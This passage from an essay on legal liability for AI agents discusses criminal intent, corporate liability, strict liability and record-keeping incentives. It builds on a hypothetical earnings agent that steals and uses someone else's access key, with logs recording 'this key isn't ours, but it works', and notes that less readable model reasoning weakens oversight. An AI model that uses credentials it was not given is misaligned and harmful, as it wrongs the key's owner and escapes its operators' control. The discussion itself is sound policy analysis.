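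If a person had done that, a prosecutor would want to know whether the person knew the tip was false, because a crime generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind (Just Security). But O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that the law imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent isn't one, so it is unclear how an agent could break the law at all.

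Prosecuting the company is also difficult. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* explains that American law holds a corporation responsible for what its employees do in the course of their work, while English law focuses on its senior managers. Both require someone in the company to have a guilty mind. If the earnings agent steals a key and no employee wanted it to, there may be no such person.

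The case against the firm would then depend on what its staff knew or should have known, and so partly on the model's monitorability. If earlier logs contain the sentence "this key isn't ours, but it works", a lawyer can ask why nobody acted on it. If the model had done the same things without writing any intelligible reasoning, the firm could more plausibly say that the logins looked routine and that nobody could have foreseen a theft. As models' written reasoning becomes less informative, that defence may get easier to make.

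The argument is weaker where liability doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. The owner of the stolen key could then recover the cost without proving what the agent intended or what the firm knew. A court could also find a company negligent for selling an agent with internet access and no means of monitoring it. Rules like these would make an unreadable model more of a legal risk to its developer. But they would not help a regulator determine whether the theft was a one-off or a tendency, which it needs to know before letting the agent back on the market.

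Liability based on knowledge can also discourage developers from keeping records. A firm creates evidence against itself by keeping and studying readable logs, and could truthfully claim ignorance if it deleted them unread after a week. This incentive grows as courts rely more heavily on what the records contain, unless the law also specifies which records developers must keep and for how long.
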